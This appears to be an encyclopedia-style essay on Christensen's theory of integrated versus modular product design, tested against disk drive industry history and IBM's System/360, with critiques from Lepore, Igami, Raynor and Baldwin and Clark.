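# Integrated and modular product designs over a technology's life, from disk drives to AI agents

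## Integrated and modular designs, and Christensen's prediction

A product's architecture is how its jobs are divided among its parts and how those parts connect. In an integrated design, engineers develop the parts together, so changing one requires changing others. In a modular design, the parts connect through fixed, published interfaces, so a maker or buyer can change or purchase each part separately. An interface is the agreed description of how two parts connect and what each must provide to the other. Most products mix the two designs. A car may have a body that engineers had to design as a whole and a radio that anyone can replace.

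Clayton Christensen (1952–2020), a Harvard Business School professor known for his work on why successful companies fail, argued that tightly integrated products beat products assembled from standard modules while a technology is not yet good enough for its users. Once the technology is more than good enough, modular products take over. Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002), in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, deduced this rule as a guide for managers deciding what to make in-house and what to buy. Christensen and Michael Raynor gave it its best-known form in chapter 5 of *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). The rule grew out of Christensen's earlier research on disk drives. People have since applied it to computers, cars, phones and, recently, artificial intelligence, where a company can build one general agent to do a whole job or offer separate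 services for customers to combine.

### One trailer, two designs

*The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) illustrates the difference with a small cargo trailer that has six jobs: connect to the vehicle, keep the weather off the cargo, reduce air drag, carry the load, cushion the ride and pass the weight to the road. The modular trailer has one part for each job, namely a hitch, a box, a fairing, a bed, springs and wheels. The integrated trailer has no separate springs. The maker cuts slots in the shell, and the strip between two slots flexes as a spring, so the same piece of metal shelters the cargo and cushions the ride.

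Ulrich's definition of a modular design requires one part per job and uncoupled interfaces. An interface is uncoupled when a useful change to one part does not force a change to its neighbor. If the box grips the edge of the bed in a groove cut to the bed's exact thickness, a thicker bed for heavier loads needs a new box. The two parts are therefore coupled, even though each has its own job.

The choice of design affects how many types of part a maker needs. If buyers want two kinds of hitch, a fairing or none, and three grades each of weather protection, load rating and suspension, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 different trailers to offer. The modular maker can assemble all of them from 13 types of part (Ulrich gives the total as 12, but his list adds up to 13). The integrated maker needs 73, because each large piece does several jobs and needs a separate version for every combination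 of the options for those jobs.

In return, the maker of an integrated product can save weight. Some high-performance motorcycles have no separate frame, because the casing of the engine and gearbox is strong enough to hold the machine together. Weight, size, noise and fuel efficiency depend on nearly every part. Ulrich calls these global characteristics and argues that only an integrated design can optimize them. A modular design often does better on characteristics that depend on one part, such as the brightness of a tail lamp or the life of a tire, because a specialist supplier has spent years refining the standard component.

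### Design and ownership

Integrated design concerns how a product is engineered, which is a separate matter from vertical integration, where one firm owns the production of several successive layers of a product. A single firm can make every part of a modular product. One company could make all six trailer modules itself, and General Motors did something similar when it used its own Quad-4 engine in several products.

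Christensen had an argument for moving between the two. *AI Integration and Modularization*, an article in Ben Thompson's technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, quotes the key passage from *The Innovator's Solution*. Christensen and Raynor held that a company with an interdependent product must control the design and manufacture of every critical component to make any of them. Their example was the early mainframe computer. No company could have operated as a contract manufacturer of mainframes, because the machine's design and the craft of building it depended on each other. Nor could a company have survived by selling operating systems, core memory or logic circuits to the mainframe makers, because engineers had to work those out together, over repeated rounds.

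Integrated designs plausibly favor integrated companies, but the link is weaker than they made it sound. Two firms can redesign a part jointly, and a single firm can run its divisions at arm's length. The success of vertically integrated companies is therefore only indirect evidence about integrated designs.

### Why the advantage should change sides

Christensen explained the mechanism in a March 2004 talk to an open-source software conference, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* reproduces. He charted two lines over time, one for the performance customers can use and one for the performance companies supply. The supply line is almost always steeper. Carmakers offer better engines every year, he said, but the police limit how much of the engine a driver can use. Early users of word processors had to stop typing and wait for Intel's 286 chip to catch up, but by 2004 Intel's fastest chips were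 far faster than most office workers needed. Overshoot begins where the lines cross, after which the product performs better than a given group of customers can use or will pay for.

Before the crossing, companies compete by making the best product they can, and a standard interface limits them by ruling out any design that crosses the interface. If an industry standard required trailer springs to bolt on beneath the bed, nobody could sell the slotted shell, however light it was. Christensen and Raynor write that standardization takes "too many degrees of design freedom away from engineers", and a company that accepts this loss falls behind a rival that does not. According to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, research managers face a similar trade-off, since modular designs make R&D more predictable but tend to bring small improvements, while tightly coupled designs are riskier but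 more likely to bring a breakthrough.

After the crossing, engineers can give up some performance without losing the sale. Customers may still accept a better product, but they will not pay more for it. They now reward companies that offer speed, convenience and customization. Modules help because a maker can upgrade one part without redesigning the rest and can mix parts to order. They also let several teams try rival versions of the same part. Christensen's example in 2004 was the car. Designing a new model took two years, down from six. A Toyota dealer could deliver a car built to a customer's specification in five days. Dana, which used to sell axles to carmakers, now sold them a complete rolling chassis. He offered these as illustrations and did not try to show that modularity had caused the speed. Christensen also thought that when one layer of an industry becomes modular, profits move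 to a neighboring layer.

Ulrich's distinctions suggest some caution about both halves of the argument. Modularity carries a heavy penalty when customers need an improvement in a global property, such as lower weight. If they need a local improvement, such as a brighter lamp, a modular product may perform best from the start. Integrated designs can also provide variety and speed. A factory with computer-controlled rolling and laser-cutting machines could make all 73 parts of the integrated trailer in small batches at reasonable cost. The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, a guide from an industry standards body, describes the clothing retailer Zara, which designs, makes and ships new garments within weeks. The guide reports that Christensen's own institute credits this speed to an interdependent architecture.

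### Customers who differ

The line for what customers can use represents the median customer. Customers vary widely, from those with demanding applications who are never satisfied with the best product available to those who get more than they need from a very modest one. The crossing therefore comes at different times for different groups. Christensen and colleagues concluded in 2002 that vertical integration is most advantageous in tiers of the market where products fall short of customers' needs, and tends to be a handicap where products exceed them. Once a market is large, integrated firms will often dominate its most demanding tiers while specialists, each making one layer, dominate the rest.

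Evidence from the early American car industry fits this. *Innovation, Modularity, and Vertical Deintegration* links growing modularity to a decline in in-house production, and finds that makers in the higher market segments were more vertically integrated than their lower-price rivals. Its explanation differs slightly from Christensen's. Makers of expensive cars wanted unique components to set their cars apart, and buyers can value that distinctiveness even when performance is already good enough.

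*Integrative Capabilities, Vertical Integration, and Innovation Over Successive Technology Lifecycles* offers a rival explanation for why integrated firms and specialists coexist. It argues that a firm may rationally stay integrated, and keep paying for the skills that integration requires, even through periods when cheaper specialists cause it losses. If so, the two kinds of firm could share a market for years without serving different tiers. Distinguishing this explanation from the one based on tiers requires data on who buys from whom.

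### Three conditions for a workable interface

Performance to spare does not guarantee that modules will fit together. Christensen and Raynor set three conditions that an interface must meet before one firm can safely buy a part from another, and the Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* still uses their names for them:

- **Specifiability.** Supplier and buyer know which attributes of the part matter to the whole product and which do not.
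- **Verifiability.** They can measure those attributes, and so check that the part meets the specification.
- **Predictability.** No poorly understood interactions run across the interface, so the buyer knows how the part will behave once it is in place.

A trailer maker buying springs from outside might specify stiffness and bolt spacing, ignore color, and test each delivery on a rig. This meets the need for specification and measurement. But even if every part passes its test, the trailer will fail if the springs cause a vibration at highway speed that cracks the bed. Where such surprises are likely, the same team or organization has to develop both parts together.

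These conditions concern what engineers know, whereas overshoot concerns what customers want, and either can occur without the other. Engineers may understand an interface perfectly while the product is still too weak for its buyers, or customers may have all the performance they can use before anyone knows how the parts interact. The two are still connected, because a maker with performance to spare can order springs much stronger than necessary and worry less about their exact behavior.

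### A worked example

In a 2004 talk, Christensen cited an article by a Bell Labs researcher and said that chip factories made 60% more transistors available on a given area of silicon each year, while circuit designers could use only 20% more. This example applies those rates, so performance grows 60% a year and customers' needs grow 20%. The other numbers are invented. The best integrated product scores 100 in year 0, and the best modular product always scores 25% less. Undemanding customers need a score of 200 in year 0, and demanding customers need 800. Each tier of customers switches to the modular product in the first year it meets their need.

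| Year | Integrated product | Modular product | Need of undemanding tier | Need of demanding tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 200 | 800 |
| 3 | 410 | 307 | 346 | 1,382 |
| 4 | 655 | 492 | 415 | 1,659 |
| 8 | 4,295 | 3,221 | 860 | 3,440 |
| 9 | 6,872 | 5,154 | 1,032 | 4,128 |

In year 3, only the integrated product is good enough for undemanding customers. They switch to the modular one in year 4, and demanding customers switch in year 9. From year 4 through year 8, the modular product leads among undemanding customers and the integrated product leads among demanding ones.

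The general formula for the crossing date is

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{N}{(1-p)\,P}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1+s}{1+u}\right)}$$

where $N$ is the tier's need in year 0, $P$ the integrated product's score in year 0, $p$ the modular penalty, $s$ the yearly growth in performance supplied and $u$ the yearly growth in need. It gives 3.4 years for the undemanding tier and 8.2 for the demanding one.

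The timing of the switches depends far more on how fast needs grow than on the size of the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 50% delays each switch by only a year, to years 5 and 10. If needs rise by 50% a year instead of 20%, the switches come in years 16 and 37, and if needs rise as fast as performance, they never come. Predicting when a switch will come therefore requires knowing how quickly customers find uses for more performance, which is usually the hardest of these quantities to measure. The arithmetic assumes that the penalty stays constant and that customers don't value extra performance once they have enough.

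### What would count against the prediction

A modular design that won while its customers still needed better performance would contradict Christensen's prediction. He comes close to describing one in the Asymco transcript, where he says that early Macintosh computers were much better than IBM's crash-prone machines and calls IBM's open architecture "prematurely modular". Modular machines still came to dominate, which fits his explanation only if they had become good enough first.

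An integrated design that keeps winning long after overshoot would be just as damaging to Christensen's prediction. Thompson accepts Christensen and Raynor's account of the early stage but rejects their account of what follows, at least for consumer goods. He argues in Stratechery that modular products have drawbacks in look, feel and ease of use that don't show up in price comparisons, and that some consumers will keep paying to avoid them. A defender of the prediction can answer that look and feel were not yet good enough. This may be true of a particular product, but one can say it of any integrated product that sells.

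If the only sign that customers had enough performance is that they bought the modular product, then overshoot is a label attached after the fact, and no outcome could refute the theory. An observer can look for better signs beforehand, such as buyers who refuse to pay extra for the next improvement, or capacity that lies idle, as in the transistor figures.

Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, answer the complaint about hindsight as it applies to Christensen's wider theory of how newcomers overtake established firms. They report that forecasts published in 2004 proved consistent with later events in four of six industries. That is a small sample, and the forecasts concerned the fate of leading companies, not the design of their products. They also distinguish exceptions, which a theory can explain, from anomalies, which it cannot. An airplane in flight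 is an exception to the rule that things fall, but physicists can explain it, so it does not count against the theory of gravity. Hotels seem to be an exception too. Cheap chains have struggled to challenge luxury ones, but Christensen's model gives no reason to expect them to succeed, because what hotels offer improves so slowly. This explanation is fair because anyone could have checked the rate of improvement in advance.

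More recently the claim has softened. The Christensen Institute's *What is Modularity Theory?* (2025) describes neither architecture as inherently better and says the choice between them predicts how quickly customers will adopt a product. Without a stated timetable, it is hard to think of a market that would refute this. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor named a winner for each stage, and industrial cases can prove them wrong if someone first determines how much performance a given group of customers needed and only then looks at what they bought.

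## Disk drives from the 1970s to today

Christensen (1997) measured how much storage each group of computer buyers was getting, and treated whose drives they bought as a separate question. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, he recalls that a friend recommended studying the disk drive industry because its companies come and go almost as fast as fruit flies. He compiled the specifications of every model introduced worldwide from 1975 to 1994.

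A disk drive stores data on spinning disks of aluminum or glass with a magnetic coating. One motor spins the disks, and another moves an arm across them, like the arm of a record player. The arm carries a tiny electromagnet called the head. The direction of the current through the head determines the direction in which it magnetizes each spot on the disk, so a track of spots can record ones and zeros. To read the data, the head passes over the spots again and picks up the small currents they induce. IBM built the first disk drive between 1952 and 1956. It was the size of a large refrigerator and stored 5 megabytes (MB) on fifty 24-inch disks.

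A disk drive is both a part of a computer and an assembly of smaller parts, so a company can be vertically integrated in two ways. It can build drives for its own computers, as IBM did, and it can also make the heads and disks for its drives instead of buying them. Christensen's history of the 1970s and 1980s is mostly about companies that made both computers and drives, while the later history depends on who made the heads and disks.

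### Smaller disks for new kinds of computer

Disks shrank in steps, and each new size sold first to a different group of computer makers.

| Disk size | Introduced | First main buyers | Early sellers | How makers of the previous type responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch, sealed | 1973 | Mainframe makers | Established drive makers | They led the change |
| 8-inch | 1978–1980 | Minicomputer makers | Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam, Quantum | Two-thirds never offered it |
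| 5.25-inch | 1980 | Desktop computer makers | Seagate, MiniScribe, Computer Memories, International Memories | Half offered it by 1985, and the rest never did |
| 3.5-inch | 1984 | Makers of portables and small desktops | Rodime, Conner Peripherals | 35% offered it by 1988 |
| 2.5-inch | 1989 | Notebook makers | Prairietek, then Conner | Conner took 95% of the market by the end of 1990 |

The 8-inch drive eventually replaced the 14-inch drive in a market that had no use for it at first. Around 1980, mainframe makers wanted drives of 300 to 400 MB, but the first 8-inch models held only 10 to 40 MB. They sold instead to companies such as Wang and Digital Equipment, which made desk-side minicomputers. The 14-inch drives were too big and expensive for these machines, so the companies paid more per megabyte to get a small drive. The disk capacity of a typical minicomputer then grew about 25%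 a year, while the capacity of 8-inch drives grew more than 40%. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives held enough for cheaper mainframes and cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives.

Christensen's growth rates suggest that the more demanding mainframe customers switched much later. A typical mainframe came with 130 MB of disk capacity in 1974, and that figure rose 15% a year, which gives about 350 MB in 1981. A typical 8-inch drive held 60 MB that year. Assuming one drive per machine and 40% annual growth in drive capacity, it would have caught up with the typical mainframe's capacity only around 1990.

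The 5.25-inch drive was also worse by its predecessor's standards. In 1981 it held 10 MB, compared with 60 MB for an 8-inch drive, took 160 milliseconds to find data instead of 30, and cost $200 per megabyte instead of $50. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21, and the whole drive cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, so it suited desktop computers. Its capacity then grew about 50% a year, twice as fast as the capacity of a typical desktop machine.

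Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985. It showed them to its existing customers, who wanted 40 to 60 MB for their next desktop computers. The prototypes held 20 MB and cost more per megabyte. Seagate's managers cut their sales forecast and canceled the project. Conner began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 and took in $113 million in its first year, nearly all of it from the computer maker Compaq. Seagate followed in early 1988, the year 3.5-inch drives caught up with the capacity desktop buyers were getting.

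The move to 2.5-inch drives went differently because notebook makers were already buying Conner's 3.5-inch drives. Conner followed its customers to the smaller size, and Prairietek, the start-up that first made 2.5-inch drives, was bankrupt by late 1991. This supports Christensen's view that existing customers steer a company's choices, since Conner, an established firm, moved quickly once its customers wanted the new product.

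To measure how much disk capacity buyers needed, Christensen took the capacity shipped with the median-priced computer in each category and fitted a line through the yearly figures, as he explains in his 1993 article *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*. This may understate need, because buyers might have used more capacity than they bought at the going price. The price per megabyte was falling about 5% a quarter, and someone who bought 40 MB one year might have filled 80 MB if it had been available for the same price. The measure is at least not circular, because it does not depend on which company or design won.

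### New companies and specialized companies

This history can support the claim that new companies displaced established ones and the separate claim that specialists displaced vertically integrated companies. Only the second claim is relevant to integration.

New companies replaced most of the old ones. In 1976, seventeen fairly large, diversified companies made disk drives. By 1995, all of them except IBM's drive operation had failed or been acquired. Another 129 companies entered during those years. Entrants led each disruptive change in drive size, but 109 of the 129 failed. Many also chose designs that never caught on. One company spent more than a decade trying to sell a 14-inch drive with a separate head for every track.

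Specialist drive makers also grew. In 1976 computer makers built about half of all drives, by value, for their own machines. About a quarter were sold to other computer makers, and most of the rest were cheaper copies of IBM drives for IBM's customers. By the mid-1980s about three-quarters of world output was sold to other computer makers. Christensen concluded in 1993 that "tightly focused, less integrated independent companies" had displaced most of the integrated firms that founded the industry.

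Changes in disk size are weak evidence that specialization caused this. Christensen left vertically integrated firms out of part of his 1993 analysis because he assumed that a company like IBM adopted a new size when its computer business needed one. In the most famous upsets, specialists beat other specialists. Seagate and other entrants overtook 8-inch makers that were recent entrants themselves, and Conner, a spinoff from Seagate and MiniScribe, then beat Seagate to the 3.5-inch market. IBM, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, which all made computers, were still making drives in 1996.

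Some of the specialists' gain also came from a change of ownership. Control Data was by far the largest integrated company selling drives to other computer makers. When Seagate bought its drive business in 1989, Control Data's market share moved from the integrated category to the start-up category in Christensen's figures. The figures would have shown specialists gaining even if the same factories had kept making the same drives.

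A simpler explanation for much of the shift is that the specialists gained more customers. Newer computer companies such as Wang, Prime and Nixdorf did not make drives and had to buy them. IBM did not sell its advanced components on the open market. Many outsiders thought it feared strengthening the government's antitrust case against it, though none of the IBM engineers and executives Christensen interviewed gave that reason. Cheap manufacturing also helped some specialists. MiniScribe nearly failed in 1983 after losing a large customer, but it moved production to Singapore and by 1988 was the top producer of 3.5-inch drives.

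It is harder to say whether the small drives were modular. Entrants generally built them from off-the-shelf components, and Christensen thought drives of different sizes improved at similar rates because all their makers could get the same new components. But entrants still had to design a new arrangement for them. An 8-inch drive typically had a 110-volt motor in one corner that turned the disks with a belt, while a 5.25-inch drive had a flat 12-volt motor directly beneath the spindle. This was an architectural innovation, a change in how parts fit together that leaves the parts largely unchanged. Ulrich also counts small size among the properties that only an integrated design can optimize.

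Established firms were as good as entrants at this kind of design. Christensen compared how much performance the two groups got from a given set of components and found no statistically significant difference.

When better performance required entirely new components, large established companies led. Around 1980, drive makers were approaching the limits of ferrite heads and oxide-coated disks. They turned to heads and disks made with very thin films of metal, a technique from the chip industry. The pioneers of thin-film disks, including IBM, Control Data and Digital Equipment, each spent more than eight years and $50 million developing them. IBM and its rivals each spent over $100 million on thin-film heads. About sixty companies entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four tried to gain a performance advantage by using thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed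 commercially.

This episode fits the first half of Christensen's theory better than the changes in drive size do. Several of the pioneers were integrated firms, and they led where existing components were nearing their limits. The firms' size and money explain this about as well, though, since few start-ups could spend $100 million developing a head.

### Lepore's objections and Raynor's reply

In *The Disruption Machine*, a 2014 New Yorker article, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's account, including his treatment of Seagate as a victim of the 3.5-inch drive. According to Slate (2014), she pointed out that Seagate was still a leading company. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* reports that she also argued that Seagate grew after 1989 while many of the entrants disappeared.

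Lepore also objected to Christensen's definition of success, which she called arbitrary. He counted a company as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989, whatever happened to it afterward. Rodime, the Scottish start-up that developed the first 3.5-inch drive, probably met this test because its revenue passed $100 million, but it left the market in 1991. The choice of end date matters even more for Conner. It was ahead of Seagate in drives for personal computers in 1993, but Seagate bought it in 1996.

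Raynor, Christensen's co-author, defends the theory in *Of waves and ripples*. He argues that any definition of business success is arbitrary, because every company fails eventually, and that Lepore never showed that a different threshold would change the results. He also thinks she misread the theory. In his reading, it describes one way a newcomer can enter a market, and it does not require the newcomer to stay on top or the upheaval to continue. Lepore had pointed out that the divisions dominating the industry in 2014 had also led it in the 1980s. Raynor replies that a wave of disruption can end and leave an industry calm for decades.

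Raynor is right that an industry's calm today does not disprove the earlier upheaval. But his version of the theory is more modest than the one that made Christensen famous. The subtitle of *The Innovator's Dilemma* is "when new technologies cause great firms to fail", and Raynor says not to read too much into it. He also does not report how the results change under other thresholds, which would have settled that part of the dispute.

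Christensen had addressed Seagate's survival in a footnote 21 years before Lepore's article. By 1988, he wrote, 3.5-inch drives were cutting into Seagate's desktop sales and its revenue was stagnating. Most industry observers thought Seagate's 1989 purchase of Control Data's drive business had saved the company, and Christensen agreed. By 1993 Seagate was a weak third in its original market, behind Conner and Quantum, and its strength came almost entirely from the business it had bought.

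The footnote is a good answer to Lepore's point about Seagate, at least up to 1993. It also weakens the idea that specialists won because they were specialized. Seagate, the industry's most successful start-up, was good at making drives in large volumes, but it was in trouble until it acquired advanced component technology, including the ability to make thin-film heads, from Control Data, an integrated computer company.

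Counting which companies survived takes judgment. Quantum was a leading maker of 8-inch drives that almost completely missed the 5.25-inch generation. As its revenue collapsed in 1986 and 1987, it absorbed a partly owned subsidiary that had a 3.5-inch product, and the subsidiary's executives took over. Christensen counted this as the end of the old Quantum and the start of a new company, although a count based only on company names would list Quantum as a survivor.

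### Igami's estimate of why incumbents were late

Christensen blamed the delays of established firms on their customers. The economist Mitsuru Igami tested another explanation, that a company selling an old product gains less from launching a new one. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to separate three forces:

- **Cannibalization.** A new drive takes some of its sales from the company's own old drives. This gives an incumbent a reason to wait that an entrant does not have.
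- **Preemption.** By moving early, an incumbent can make the market less attractive to potential rivals. This gives it a reason to hurry.
- **Cost differences.** Developing the new drive may be cheaper for an incumbent, which has experience, or more expensive, if its organization resists change.

Igami described the method in a 2011 draft. He digitized data by hand from 23 annual volumes of an industry publication and analyzed the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers. He first estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, which shows how much a new drive would reduce sales of the old one. He then worked out production costs and the profit a company could expect with any given number of competitors. Finally, he modeled companies that look ahead when deciding whether to enter, leave, continue with the old drive or launch the new one. He estimated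 the cost of launching as the value that made the companies' actual decisions most likely. He could then remove one force at a time from the model to see how the industry would have developed without it.

In the published version, cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents lagged even though they had strong reasons to preempt rivals and could innovate at substantially lower cost than entrants. That cost advantage is consistent with Christensen's finding that established firms had the necessary engineering skill. Some of what looks like organizational inertia may therefore have been a sensible decision to protect existing profits.

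Christensen would have disputed part of this. He argued that Seagate could have sold 3.5-inch drives in 1985 without cannibalizing its own sales, because the first customers were makers of portable computers, whom Seagate did not serve. Seagate waited until the smaller drives threatened its desktop business, and by then each one it sold replaced a sale of its larger drives. As late as 1991 it had sold almost no 3.5-inch drives to makers of portables, and it shipped many of its 3.5-inch drives in frames that fitted the space for a 5.25-inch drive. Igami studied competition within the desktop market, where the two sizes were substitutes, so his estimate may explain why companies were slow to replace their desktop drives but not why they overlooked portables.

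The estimate does not test Christensen's claim about integration, because Igami sorted companies into incumbents and entrants without considering whether they made their own heads. A company that bought all its heads and one that made them all would have the same reason to delay if both earned good profits from 5.25-inch drives.

### New heads and the modularity trap

Heads changed again in the early 1990s, when makers began using magneto-resistive heads. Older heads used the same coil to write and read data, and read it by detecting the currents that passing magnetic spots induced in the coil. A magneto-resistive head reads with a separate strip of material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The strip can detect weaker signals, so makers could pack smaller spots more closely together. But the new signal behaved differently, so engineers had to adjust the disk's coating,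 the head's height above the disk and the electronics that decoded the signal to suit one another.

Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki argued in *The Modularity Trap* (2001) that changes like this one can turn a modular technology back into an integrated one. A drive maker organized around buying standard heads and disks may no longer have the engineers, or the habits of cooperation, to work out how the parts affect each other. It does well while the interfaces between parts work, but falls behind when they stop working. The new heads removed predictability, one of Christensen and Raynor's conditions for a workable interface, because a head could pass every test on its own and still perform badly in a finished drive.

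Christensen names IBM, Seagate and Quantum as the leaders in developing magneto-resistive heads. IBM had long experience making heads, and Seagate had gained experience through Control Data. Their lead is consistent with a modularity trap, though they were also the industry's largest firms and could best afford the research.

In Christensen's theory, products can return to integrated designs only if their performance becomes inadequate again. By his measure, 3.5-inch drives had caught up with desktop buyers' needs in 1988, a few years before the new heads arrived. His theory therefore implies that these buyers should have been moving toward modular drives, but the technology was making drives less modular.

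One possible answer is that new software soon raised the amount of storage people needed. Another is that capacity was the wrong thing to measure. When each disk holds more data, a maker can reach the same capacity with fewer disks and heads, which lowers the cost of the drive. An integrated design could then win on price among customers who already had enough storage. Christensen's account of overshoot hardly allows for this, because it treats the integrated design's advantage as extra performance that such customers will not pay for.

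### The three remaining makers

The disk drive industry once had dozens of companies and now has three. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2016) studied how about a dozen global makers became three between 1996 and 2015. Seagate bought Conner, Maxtor and Samsung's drive business. Western Digital bought Hitachi's drive business, which had earlier taken over IBM's. Toshiba bought Fujitsu's. Igami and Uetake concluded from simulations that the best policy would block mergers once five or fewer companies remain, so by their analysis the industry consolidated too far.

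Seagate and Western Digital make most of their own heads and disks. Western Digital became integrated largely through acquisitions, buying the assets of the head maker Read-Rite in 2003 and the disk maker Komag in 2007. Toshiba, the smallest of the three remaining drive makers, relies on outside suppliers, chiefly TDK for heads and Resonac for disks. The two largest began as specialists and later took component production in-house, the reverse of the path Christensen's theory describes for a maturing product.

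Heat-assisted recording has made the parts even more interdependent. Very small magnetic spots lose their data unless the coating holds its magnetization firmly, but an ordinary head cannot write to such a coating. A heat-assisted head has a laser that briefly heats the spot so the head can write to it before it cools. The laser, the structure that focuses its light, and a coating that can survive repeated heating must all work together. Seagate introduced a line of these drives in 2024, holding 30 terabytes or more, about six million times the capacity of IBM's first drive.

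Seagate's lead fits the theory, but Western Digital was just as integrated and kept refining older recording methods for longer. Toshiba has worked on new recording methods jointly with its suppliers. If Toshiba keeps pace, common ownership will look less important than close cooperation between engineers.

Flash memory has replaced disk drives in most laptops, and most disk capacity now goes to data centers. A data center with higher-capacity drives needs fewer of them, and less space and electricity, to store the same data. Its operator therefore has a reason to pay for more capacity long after a laptop owner would have stopped. Integrated makers lead among these customers, as Christensen's theory predicts.

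High fixed costs would also favor a few large makers that produce their own components, whatever customers needed. Profits are hard to use as a test of the theory for a similar reason. The drives are integrated products within a modular system, since they still connect to servers through standard interfaces. Christensen would therefore expect the drive makers to earn good profits, but so would most economists, because only three sellers are left.

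## The IBM System/360 and the value of separate modules

In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of mainframe computers in which a customer could replace one part and keep the rest. The companies that sold cheaper copies of IBM's disk drives in the 1970s depended on this design. It fits awkwardly with Christensen's use of the early mainframe as an example of a product that nobody could divide among suppliers. It also led two other Harvard Business School professors, Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, to a different account of why modular designs win.

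### One family of computers

At the start of the 1960s, IBM sold several lines of computers that could not run one another's programs. Each line had its own instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, so a customer who outgrew one machine had to rewrite its software for the next. Baldwin and Clark told The Innovation Show, a business podcast, that many customers refused to upgrade. They also write in *Design Rules* (2000), excerpted in Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000), that IBM's engineers had to design every new system from scratch while support for the old ones was becoming a nightmare.

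In 1961, according to IBM's history, the company set up a task force named SPREAD to solve the problem. Baldwin and Clark write that IBM sent a group of engineers to a Connecticut motel late that year and told them not to come out until they had an answer. They proposed a single family of computers, from small to large, that would all run the same programs. The plan would replace every computer the company sold and cost $5 billion over four years, and an IBM retrospective calls the internal debates over it "fierce". In O'Reilly's *Case Study*, Fred Brooks, who managed the System/360's development, describes the boldest decision, which was to stop developing all six of IBM's existing product lines. This exposed their users to offers from rivals whose computers could run the old programs.

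The engineers made the new computers compatible by making certain decisions in advance for everyone. Baldwin and Clark call such decisions design rules. The System/360's design rules included the instruction set, the data format, and a standard interface through which a processor exchanged data with disk drives, tape drives and printers. Anyone who followed the rules could design a part without consulting the people who designed the others.

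The rules did not specify how each part worked internally. The smallest models moved data 8 bits at a time and the largest moved 64. Many models used microcode, stored sequences of small steps that let cheap circuits carry out complicated commands, though slowly. The fastest models used hardwired logic instead. A customer could start with a small model and move to a large one while keeping the same programs.

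### Drives from other companies

The same rules let other companies sell parts for IBM's computers. In *Design rules: past and future* (2023), Baldwin describes how makers of "plug-compatible" equipment connected their devices through the interfaces IBM had designed for its own. These interfaces were too simple to patent, so IBM could not stop anyone from using them. IBM sued some of the companies for stealing trade secrets, and they countersued for antitrust violations and predatory pricing. The courts mostly upheld IBM's claims, but the damages were small, and by then many of the companies had secure businesses.

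IBM's leasing terms helped competing drive makers. IBM preferred to lease its equipment, and ebbemunk.dk's *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers* gives the standard terms as a monthly rent with 30 days' notice. A customer could therefore return an IBM drive and plug in another company's at little risk. IBM had also trained some of its competitors, engineers who left its San Jose plant to start disk drive companies.

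By the early 1970s, outside companies were selling storage and memory for the System/360, and they later sold processors. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) reports that their devices always cost less than IBM's and were often faster. Twelve new branches of the computer industry appeared between 1965 and 1975. More than 200 companies had entered by 1980, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems.

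IBM still did well. It had 74% of the computer market in 1964, and its managers found that the whole line stayed very profitable as long as they controlled the system's development. But in 1980 the combined market value of the industry's other companies overtook IBM's. Baldwin and Henkel (2014) describe the general problem that a modular design can make a system more valuable but also make it harder for the designer to protect its intellectual property and collect that value.

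Baldwin and Clark concluded that the System/360's design caused the industry to break up. Baldwin has since conceded that they inferred this from a single case and the order of events. IBM's prices and the expertise of its former engineers would have attracted competitors anyway. Without a common interface, though, each competitor would have needed to sell a whole computer and persuade customers to rewrite their programs for it.

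### A module as an option

In finance, an option is the right to do something later without the obligation to do it. Baldwin and Clark argued that a modular product gives its owner an option on each part. For example, the owner can install a new disk drive if it is better than the old one, or keep the old one if the new drive is worse.

Baldwin's example is a computer with four parts: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Engineers redesign all four, and each new part has an even chance of being worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. Suppose two turn out better and two worse. The maker of an integrated computer must take all four or none, so it gains nothing. The maker of a modular computer keeps the two good parts and gains $40. Across all possible results, the average gain is $40 for the modular computer and $15 for the integrated one.

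This follows from a simple inequality. If $a$ and $b$ are the gains or losses from two new parts, then

$$\max(a,0)+\max(b,0)\;\ge\;\max(a+b,\,0).$$

The left side is the gain from choosing each part separately, and the right side is the gain from accepting or rejecting both together. The two are equal when the parts always succeed or fail together. The economist Robert Merton published a general version of this inequality in 1973. Financial economists summarize it by saying that a portfolio of options is worth more than an option on a portfolio.

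*Design Rules* names six ways to change a design, which Baldwin and Clark call operators.

| Operator | What designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divide a design into independent modules | IBM's division of the System/360 |
| Substituting | Replace one version of a module with another | A plug-compatible drive in place of IBM's |
| Augmenting | Add a module that does something new | VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program |
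| Excluding | Leave modules out, so that buyers can start with a minimal system | Digital Equipment's computers |
| Inverting | Turn a function buried in several modules into a shared one with its own design rules | The Unix operating system |
| Porting | Make a module work in other systems | Unix, which programmers could move between computers because it was written in the language C |

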